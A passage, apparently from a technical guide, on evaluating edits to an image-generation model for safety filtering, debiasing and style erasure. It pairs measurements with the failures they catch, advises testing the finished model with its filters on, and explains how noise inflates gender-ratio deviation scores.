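| Share of pictures that show a recognizable person | An edit that removes people along with nudity |
| Gender and ethnicity for prompts that leave them open | Lost or lopsided debiasing |
| Attributes for prompts that specify them or imply a historical setting | Misplaced diversity |
| Unsafe images and wrongly blocked images, separately for each group | A filter that protects some groups and excludes others |
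| The erased style, similar styles and subjects linked to the style | Incomplete or excessive erasure |
| Objects, numbers and relationships, as in TIFA | Damage that FID and CLIP score miss |
| Watermark detection | An edit that makes outputs harder to trace |

These measurements all need to come from the same finished model, with its filters and prompt rewriting switched on, because that is what users encounter. Finding the cause of a conflict requires testing more versions of the model. With one edit for each of the three goals, there are eight combinations, from no edits to all three. If the developer makes the edits one after another, they also need to test different orders.

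Gender-ratio deviation ignores the direction of an imbalance, so chance differences don't cancel out when a developer averages over professions. Even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.8/√n on average, where n is the number of pictures per profession. That is 0.15 with 30 pictures, 0.07 with 150 and 0.04 with 500. A gap of 0.05 between two edits, like the one between A and B, could easily be noise if each profession has only a few dozen pictures.
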